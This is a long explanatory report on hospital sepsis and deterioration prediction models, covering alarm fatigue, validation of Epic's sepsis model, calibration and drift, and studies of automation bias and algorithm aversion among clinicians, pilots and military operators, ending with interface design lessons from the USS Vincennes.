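The model offered a net benefit only at low thresholds, which suit only a hospital that considers false alarms a minor burden. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, it caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of nearly 200,000 hospital visits. If each flagged visit took five minutes to check, staff at the nine hospitals would have spent a combined total of about 21 hours a day. They would have had to assess almost nine patients to find one with sepsis.

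### Alarm fatigue

The calculation so far assumes that nurses respond equally well to every warning. Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff who hear many needless alarms to answer late or not at all. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) cites psychology experiments in which people exposed to many false alarms quickly learned to ignore them or respond more slowly.

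Most of the hospital evidence concerns bedside monitors, which sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 patients. HealthDay reports that 11,745 alarms sounded and that nurses took at least 10.4 minutes to respond to half of them. Almost all the alarms were technically correct, but under 1% called for any action, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017).

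In the same study, nurses answered the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average, so they were evidently still listening and telling important alarms from unimportant ones. They may find this harder with warnings from a prediction model, since a true warning and a false one can look identical on a phone.

Some nurses go further and turn alarms off. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a scoping review, reports that more than half of nurses disable or silence them. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an interview study, a nurse recalls a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped. The alarm was off, and the colleague noticed late. Staff resuscitated the patient, whose recovery was "less than ideal".

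Alarms also take up 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working time, according to the systematic review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*.

Training alone may not solve the problem. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* measured response times in two intensive care units before and after a programme against alarm fatigue, leaving out responses slower than 20 seconds. The average response time rose from 1.8 to 2.3 seconds in one unit and from 3.2 to 4.7 seconds in the other. The nurses were already fast, so the programme had little room to help. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites another study, in which training that included setting alarms for each patient reduced both false alarms and fatigue.

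Alarm fatigue can cause nurses to reach fewer deteriorating patients at a threshold that flags more of them. If nurses act on 95% of warnings at the 2.6% threshold, they reach about 16 of the 20 deteriorating patients. If the extra false alarms at the 0.7% threshold lower that share to 80%, they reach about 15.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The AUROC was 0.63, and the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it flagged 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model did identify 183 patients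 with sepsis, 7% of the cases, who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between Epic's results and the Michigan team's to how sepsis was defined. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients doctors are already treating. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after treatment began.

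Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare them, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases:

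| Health system | Base rate | AUROC | Threshold score | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version of the sepsis model outperformed the old version in every health system. At the same sensitivity, the old version's positive predictive value (PPV) was 7% to 14%. But at least 74% of the new version's alarms were false in every system, and it missed 40% of sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best discrimination but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

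The 60% also leaves out some patients. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis before then. These were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, which means the model flagged only about 42% of the total in advance. Many of the excluded patients may have been obviously ill on arrival, in which case a prediction would have added little.

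Results also depend on what counts as one alarm. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most studies count each patient once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model both per patient and hour by hour at three hospitals near Boston. Counted by patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alarms for each true one. The hourly evaluation, which checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, is closer to what a nurse experiences. Its AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alarms for each true one.

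Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though the PPV stayed low. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, the same mute lowered the AUROC to 0.53, little better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones. Their hospitals used the general version of the model, so a fine-tuned version might do better.

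Some warning systems have a higher PPV. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (2026) describes a score that flags general deterioration when a patient's risk is in the top 5%. Doctors who reviewed 3,995 flagged hospital stays found real deterioration in 2,480, or 62%. But they judged with hindsight. They also did not review unflagged stays, so the figure does not show how many patients the score missed.

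### When a score of 12% does not mean 12%

The cost rule works only with calibrated scores. Scores are calibrated if they match observed rates, so that about 12 of every 100 patients with a score of 12% deteriorate. Good discrimination does not guarantee calibration. If a fault doubled every score from a calibrated model, the ranking of patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but the ward's 8% threshold would trigger warnings at a true risk of 4%.

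Epic's scores run from 0 to 100 but are not probabilities. Dutta and colleagues found that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and that no threshold gave a PPV above 50%. Displaying uncertainty well does not correct this, but a hospital can do so by recording what share of patients in each score band develop sepsis and showing that share instead of the score. It has to use its own records, because Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37.

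### Patients whom the average hides

A threshold that works on average can fail a particular group. Tuttle and colleagues applied a single threshold to all ages:

| Age | Base rate | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 0.87 | 35% | 99% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 0.86 | 59% | 91% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 0.75 | 67% | 68% | 14% |

The model ranked patients by sepsis risk most accurately in the youngest group, yet it missed almost two thirds of that group's sepsis cases because few of the patients reached the alert threshold. Patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of hospital stays but about 60% of false alarms. A lower threshold for younger patients would catch more cases and raise their false alarms from a current level of only about 60 in 7,600 stays. The youngest group had just 54 sepsis cases, so the model's true sensitivity in that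 group could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 48%.

The same study found similar performance across racial groups. Wong, Currey and colleagues also found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed the base rate. But both studies counted a case as sepsis only if the patient had received cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the test leaves out those cases and overstates the model's performance for that group.

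An average error rate can also hide a model's failures on dangerous readings. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested models that predict death in hospital. They took records of patients who had survived with healthy readings and changed one or more vital signs to critical values. The models failed to recognise 66% of the resulting cases.

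The three main models recognised between 22% and 38% of cases with one abnormal vital sign. With six abnormal signs, the best model recognised 69% and the worst 6%. Several models, including a newer transformer, did not respond to dangerously slow breathing. The researchers attribute such failures to training data with few extreme values, but adding artificial examples of patients who died did not reliably help.

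These were research models trained on public datasets, and the test was artificial, since a real patient rarely has one critical reading for 48 hours while everything else stays normal. All but 12 of the cases with altered vital signs came from five patients' records, and two doctors checked only 18 test cases directly. The results therefore do not show that hospital products miss two thirds of critical patients. They support the fixed rule from the earlier ward example, which calls a nurse at 25 breaths a minute whatever the score. A matching rule for slow breathing would cover the gap found here.

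### Drift

A model's performance can fall as patients, treatments or record-keeping change, which engineers call drift. COVID-19 caused a sudden change in hospital patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts from Epic's first sepsis model rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many alerts.

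The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The nurses' workload rose whether or not the alerts were correct. Drift is not inevitable over short periods, as Dutta and colleagues detected none in almost six months with the second version.

A warning system can also distort the data a hospital uses to check it. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert then counts as correct. But if early treatment prevents the patient from deteriorating, a useful warning can look like a false alarm.

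A fall in sensitivity is harder to spot than a sudden rise in alerts, because someone has to review the patients who deteriorated without a warning, and one ward has few of them. With 104 deteriorations a year, a drop in sensitivity from 85% to 75% would raise the number of misses from about 1.3 to 2.2 a month, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Across 30 such wards, misses would rise from 39 to 65 a month, and the hospitals could detect the change within weeks.

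## Why operators accept wrong advice or ignore good advice

The alert threshold determines which warnings reach the nurse, but the effect on the patient depends on how the nurse responds. A wrong risk score harms the patient only if the nurse accepts it, and a correct score helps only if the nurse acts on it.

People have died in war both because operators accepted wrong advice and because they rejected good advice. In Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators accepted the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's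 Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Effort, trust and attention

Some researchers think that people follow wrong advice to save effort. Checking a model's score means opening the record or counting the patient's breaths, and a nurse who already has an answer may see no reason to do either. Others think that people trust the system too much. The nurse may notice that the patient is breathing fast and still go by the score, believing that the model is more likely to be right. Another possible reason is divided attention, as when the nurse has seven other patients and is not looking at this one.

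These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Operators should catch more errors if | They should still miss errors if |
|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | The evidence against the advice is easy to reach | They have only one task, but checking is laborious |
| Too much trust | They think the system is less reliable | The evidence against the advice is in front of them |
| Attention drawn elsewhere | Monitoring is their only task | They doubt the system but are busy |

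All three explanations may be true of the same nurse on different nights, but they call for different remedies. Putting the breathing rate next to the score helps a nurse who is saving effort, but not one who sees the rate and defers to the model anyway.

### Steady automation and a second task

One of the earliest experiments in the field supports the attention explanation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed.

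The software detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, for some participants, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had a constant detection rate were substantially worse at noticing malfunctions it missed than those whose software had a varying rate. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the software's failures very efficiently, however reliable it was.

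The second task therefore had a large effect, as the attention explanation predicts. But attention cannot fully explain the result, because all the participants with three tasks were equally busy and those with variable software did better. The change in reliability every ten minutes may have reminded them that the software could fail. So a supplier who makes a model more consistent may also make its remaining failures harder for nurses on the ward to catch.

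Later reviews found automation bias even when people had only one task to do. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) summarises a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which linked the bias to mental load, particularly the difficulty of checking the system's output. Jovchevski and colleagues list some of the 2017 review's single-task examples, including searching scans for cancer and reading heart tracings that a computer has already interpreted.

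Some numbers in a system are much harder to check than others. A nurse can check the breathing rate in the record by counting breaths for a minute. The same nurse cannot recalculate the 12% prediction, and cannot check it against the patient because it concerns the next day. If the effort explanation is right, nurses will accept the 12% without thinking more often than they accept the breathing rate that way.

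An earlier review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) examined what strengthens or weakens automation bias. According to Romeo and Conti's summary, the strongest driver was a general disposition to trust. Experience and confidence in one's own judgement reduced reliance on the system, while workload, complex tasks and time pressure increased it. Each explanation can account for some of these factors, so it takes experiments to tell them apart.

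### When the instruments are always right

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that measured omission and commission errors separately. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, reported their position when they passed points on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid might be wrong or silent, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

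Over eight flights of about eight minutes each, 100 events required attention. The aid failed to report six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid reported correctly | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 events that the aid failed to report | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 3.92 wrong instructions followed | No instruction |
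| All 100 events | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that each was wrong. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

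Even so, the aid increased total correct responses by five. There were about 11 more where it was right and about 6 fewer where it failed to report an event or was wrong. If the students' behavior had stayed the same, the aid would have done more harm than good once it failed on about one event in five. That calculation treats all events as equally important. An aid that improves the average can still make the flight more dangerous if the events it fails to report are the ones that kill.

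Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) presented the 1999 findings of Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as a warning about modern cockpit design. The comparison between students with and without the aid is sound and shows that the aid caused the extra omissions, though students using a joystick don't represent airline pilots well.

The experiment provides mixed evidence on whether trust in the aid explains the errors. The aid was right 94% of the time, both in reporting events and in its instructions, but the students who used it estimated both figures at about 82%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so overestimating its accuracy cannot explain the average result. Differences between students fit the trust explanation better. Those who thought the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds, as did those who felt it had taken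 over responsibility for the task. The correlation between that feeling and commission errors was 0.66. However, the students answered these questions after the flights, and some may have been trying to explain their own behavior to themselves.

### Failing to look, or looking and deferring

A student who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the aid instead. Skitka tested this with a written scenario that gave students the gauge readings, so they did not have to look for them. Seventy students read that they were flying a twin-engined aircraft and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, each of which gave the reliability of the computer and of the gauges as percentages.

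On average, participants showed no preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source had the higher percentage, and when the two were equal they split about evenly. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably not checked the other sources before acting, which favours the effort explanation.

The scenario came from an earlier simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the healthy engine. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of pilots with the automated checklist shut it down, compared with 25% of those with a traditional one. The contrast with the written version suggests that people reason well about conflicting sources when they can see both. But the written version also gave participants the accuracy of each source, which no cockpit or ward provides. Nurses, for example, aren't told that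 a score is right 80% of the time and their own observations 90%.

Trust in computers may have more influence on whether people follow their advice when the evidence is easy to see. Jovchevski and colleagues cite earlier work by Skitka's group, which found that when all the relevant data were easily accessible, a belief that computers decide better strongly predicted who would follow a recommendation that the data contradicted. In a later study, where the information took more effort to find, the link was weak.

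Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which the operator does not consult the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the operator knows of it and follows the system anyway. The nurse who never goes to bed 14 shows the weak form, and one who counts 26 breaths a minute, reads the score of 3% and walks away shows the strong form. Most of the experimental evidence on commission errors seems to concern the weak form, although many studies record only the final decision, which does not show which form occurred.

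Some wrong approvals fit neither form because the operator had no chance to check. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of Lavender, an Israeli system that listed suspected combatants in Gaza. Analysts reportedly approved each listing after a few seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors under such a workload are wrongful use of the system, not analyst bias. Kahn and colleagues think the reported review times were probably incorrect and point instead to the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. On either account, the cause was decisions made above the analysts, and training analysts to be less trusting would not have removed it.

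### Doctors, nurses and wrong advice

Wrong advice misleads clinicians as well as students in a simulator. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that were sometimes wrong. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the wrong suggestions significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience, and less experienced readers were more likely to follow them. But experience does not always reduce errors. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

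Knowing about AI does not fully protect operators from accepting wrong advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

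Physicians given error-free recommendations named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the flawed set. The flawed set still had correct advice for three cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group was right in only about 62% of the cases where its advice was wrong. The trial had no group without AI and no group without training, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better without AI or whether the 20 hours of training helped.

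*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from an AI model. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In about 7% of all judgements made with AI, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer that matched the AI's wrong advice. The rate would be higher if it counted only the judgements where the advice was wrong.

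The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those in which the AI was right, so it understates how often experts accept wrong advice. If the AI was on the wrong side of the limit for a quarter of the images, for example, the experts would have given up a correct answer in 28% of the cases with wrong advice.

The experts did not simply copy the AI. Researchers measure such influence as the weight of advice:

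weight = (final estimate − own estimate) / (advice − own estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. Suppose an expert correctly estimates 20%, the AI says 36%, and the expert settles on 28%. The expert has moved 8 of the 16 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5, and the answer is now on the wrong side of the limit. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's own. They also note that giving good independent advice a weight of 0.5 is generally rational, and that people usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3. Some of the 7% therefore results from sensible averaging, which improved the experts' estimates overall.

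Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI, and the resulting wrong answers were further from the truth, but these reversals did not become more frequent. Experts relied on the AI less if they had more years in the field or had been more confident when working alone.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians each reviewed 21 written cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. After every case, participants learned whether the advice had been correct and won or lost points accordingly. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones.

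On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones, but they often accepted the wrong ones anyway. A hospital that surveys its nurses and finds them sceptical therefore cannot assume that they overrule wrong scores.

This pilot study used a paid online panel of nurses whose qualifications nobody verified, and nurses do not usually make the diagnoses they had to judge. Some may have accepted wrong advice because they could not tell it was wrong. That problem is separate from effort, trust or attention, and more vigilance would not solve it.

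### Cadets, crowd workers and experts at their own jobs

Kahn and colleagues studied 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

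When the AI was wrong on the easier images, the cadets changed to its answer in 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but the study does not prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so doing so is not necessarily a bias.

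Across all trials, the cadets changed their answer about as often after advice from an AI (6.5% of the time) as after advice from a human (6.1%). Special faith in computers would have produced a larger gap. The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when it was still in testing. The public responded almost the same way to both.

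Participants' motivation may explain some of the strongest evidence of automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of AI systems that explain their advice. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who earn more by working fast and had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies that did not find the bias, experts did a task that matched their own job. Other studies of experts doing their own kind of work did find the bias, but their evidence was much weaker.

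This is a good reason not to apply a figure measured in crowd workers to ward staff. But counting positive and negative studies is a crude comparison, since a small study can miss a real effect. Experts who volunteer for an experiment may also have more time and fewer interruptions than they do at work. Ziadeh and Knoche add that the bias turned up more often in tasks that involve predicting the future, which is what the ward system does.

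Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the medical evidence and judges that the studies showing harm from reliance are small, isolated or limited in design. The evidence of benefit includes large randomised trials. In Sweden, AI support raised the number of cancers radiologists found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. Both findings can be true because radiologists, like Skitka's students, can perform better on average with AI but worse on the cases where it is wrong. A trial that reports only the average will not show the second effect.

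### Why people ignore good advice

Disuse means neglecting a system that would have improved the operator's decisions. One form is alarm fatigue in nurses who hear mostly false alarms. Jovchevski and colleagues describe another, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes avoid or overrule it even when it demonstrably performs better than they do. Romeo and Conti note that the first failure can damage trust especially badly.

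Suppose a system judges 90 of 100 patients correctly and a nurse working alone judges 80 correctly. The nurse will probably see the system fail within the first dozen or so patients. If the nurse then stops using it, errors double from 10 to 20 per 100 patients. The nurse may never notice the increase, because the system's error was obvious but nobody checks the nurse's own judgments.

Warning systems are especially vulnerable to being ignored because most of their successes go unseen. In the earlier example, the ward system classified 899 patients correctly, but 882 of them triggered no warning, so the nurse mostly notices the 98 false alarms.

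In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians gained little from access to the language model GPT-4. They scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for physicians without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have rejected correct answers and others may have asked the model poor questions, so aversion to its advice is only one possible reason for the gap.

Kahn and colleagues report much more aversion than bias, with people in both groups rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI had contradicted the participant. But 702 people with five easier images each make 3,510 trials, of which about 45%, or 1,580, came with AI advice. The published count is 1,592, so it appears to include almost every trial with AI advice. If so, people who were already right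 and had nothing to change were counted as rejecting the AI.

Operators also have good reasons to reject advice. A nurse who knows that a patient takes a heart drug, and that the model misreads such patients, should overrule a low score. Disuse begins when the nurse also distrusts the model for patients it works well on. Visible errors can keep operators alert, as they did in the 1993 study of software whose reliability varied, but operators may stop using a system altogether if its mistakes are too obvious.

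### What the human check is worth

Suppliers often reply to doubts about a model's accuracy that a person reviews every output. How much this review contributes is a matter of multiplication. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases and the operator accepts a share a of its wrong advice, the errors that get through are

e × a

With an AI that errs in 5% of cases and an operator who misses 10% of its errors, 0.5% of cases end in error. If the operator accepts 60% of wrong advice, the figure is 3%. The same software is then six times as dangerous. The acceptance rates from the experiments cover almost the whole of this range:

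| People and task | Wrong advice accepted | Errors per 1,000 cases if the AI errs in 5% |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets identifying aircraft | 8.3% | 4 |
| Members of the public doing the same | 18.2% | 9 |
| Nurses and physicians judging written cases | 50% | 25 |
| Students in the flight simulator | 65% | 33 |

A hospital's safety case should not use any of these rates, because they come from other tasks and from systems that were wrong more than 5% of the time. But given how high they run, a supplier who assumes a rate of 10% without measuring it may be wrong by a factor of six.

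The operator can also turn a correct output into an error. If r is the share of correct advice that the operator rejects, and each rejection leads to a wrong decision, the total is

e × a + (1 − e) × r

With the nurses' and physicians' rates of 50% and 16%, this comes to 2.5% + 15.6%, or about 18%, compared with 5% for the AI alone. The human check improves on the AI only if r is below e × (1 − a) / (1 − e), which is 2.6% here.

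Most real cases are less severe than that result. People would probably reject less advice from a system that was right 95% of the time than from one that was right half the time. Many rejections also do little harm. A nurse who doubts a correct low score and checks on the patient loses a few minutes, but if the nurse dismisses a correct warning, the patient may die. A hospital therefore needs to know r separately for warnings and for low scores.

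Improving the model may not reduce the number of errors that get through, because operators can become more likely to accept wrong advice as it becomes rarer. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. If a supplier cuts the model's error rate from 5% to 1% but nurses' acceptance of wrong scores rises from 10% to 50%, they still accept a wrong score in 0.5% of cases. Nobody has shown that the two effects cancel exactly in practice, but a safety case should not reuse an acceptance rate from an older, less accurate version of the model.

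An average acceptance rate can be misleading. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases. Four fifths of its errors are obvious, and nurses accept 5% of those. The rest are subtle, and nurses accept 80% of them. Overall, nurses accept 20% of the model's errors, so 1% of cases end in error. A test that used only obvious errors would have predicted 0.25%. This matters because patients who confuse a model, such as a man whose drug keeps his pulse slow, may well confuse the nurse too.

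Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in the same simulator and found that the pairs were no better at avoiding either kind of error, following wrong instructions or omissions. On average, participants followed 54% of the wrong instructions. If the members of a pair had checked independently, with each missing 54%, both would have missed only 29%. Telling participants that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce errors either. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but it had no effect on omissions.

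Omissions are the greater danger to the ward's target of 1 missed deterioration in 1,000. That target allows the software to miss 1 in 100 only if the nurses' rounds catch 9 in 10 of the patients it misses. If nurses come to take the absence of an alert as reassurance and overlook 40% of these patients, roughly the rate among Skitka's students, the ward will miss 4 deteriorations in 1,000. The software would still meet its own target, so the ward would discover the problem only by measuring how many of these patients the rounds catch.

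## What the interface must show and when

Nurses can catch a model's mistakes only if they notice that something is wrong, and much of their information comes from a screen. Even when the screen shows the right figure, its users can believe the opposite. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with some 290 people on board in July 1988, the ship's consoles showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members had told the captain that it was descending.

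### What the crew of the *Vincennes* saw

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with military jets. Seven minutes later two missiles hit it. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's accounts:

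| Display | What it showed | What crew members believed |
|---|---|---|
| Large screens in front of the captain | The aircraft's position and the label "F-14", which an operator had added, but no live altitude | An Iranian fighter was approaching |
| Small readout on each console | A steady climb to almost 13,000 feet at about 380 knots | The aircraft was descending through about 7,800 feet at 445 knots |
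| Separate indicator for transponder signals | A brief military code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground | The approaching aircraft had sent the code |

The military code misled the crew because the indicator did not follow the aircraft they had selected. An operator had to set by hand the distance at which it picked up replies. He left it set to the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

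The captain was busy with the gunboats and relied on an officer beside him for news of the aircraft. That officer's console showed the aircraft's altitude rising, but he accepted spoken reports that it was descending. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat.

The crew had to identify the aircraft themselves, so Kahn and colleagues overstate what the ship's Aegis combat system did when they say it had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis did show a transponder code of the class that civilian aircraft use, but military aircraft can send those codes too.

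The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, that the captain had acted prudently on the information he received, and that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's own data. Navy medical staff suggested that stress had led a crew member to distort the readings to fit the attack he expected. General Crist thought the last report of a descent, which was false, might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

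*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the US Navy's history office, gives a different explanation for the reported descent. Aegis had first given the airliner the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131 and reused 4474 for an American jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, the answer was correct for the jet. The inquiry's timeline fits this account, because a crew member briefly selected 4474 when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, which is close to the speed the crew reported and well above the airliner's.

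The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged from the aircraft's steady climb that it was an airliner. According to Cox, the captain did not share this judgment because he assumed the *Vincennes*, with its more advanced radar, had better information.

### Information or a recommendation

The label "F-14" was a conclusion, and the altitude reading that might have cast doubt on it was on another display. A recommendation saves operators the work of interpreting readings but also lets them skip the readings. Readings alone leave the interpretation to operators, who may be too busy or inexperienced to do it well.

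*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared the two approaches by asking people to judge whether claims were true. Some received passages from a search, and others received an explanation from a language model. Both aids improved accuracy, and the explanation was significantly faster to use. But when the explanation supported the wrong verdict, participants did significantly worse than people without either aid. Each condition had only 16 participants, recruited online, so the size of these effects on a ward is unknown.

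A hospital can decide which advice the software should give outright by considering what happens if that advice is wrong. A mistaken "Check bed 14 now" wastes about five minutes, so the software can recommend it. But a patient can die if "No action needed" is wrong, so the software should show a low-scoring patient's score and readings without a green tick. A tick would encourage the nurse to skip the check meant to catch the model's misses.

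The interface must also directly show what the operator needs to know. Crowe suggested that the large screens show the word "ascending" or "descending". Officers would then not have had to compare the current altitude with one they remembered. On the ward, "breathing 26, up from 16" likewise shows the change, so staff don't have to recall the earlier rate.

### Confidence

A confidence display is meant to direct the operator's limited checking time to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and a traffic-light confidence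 signal beside each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

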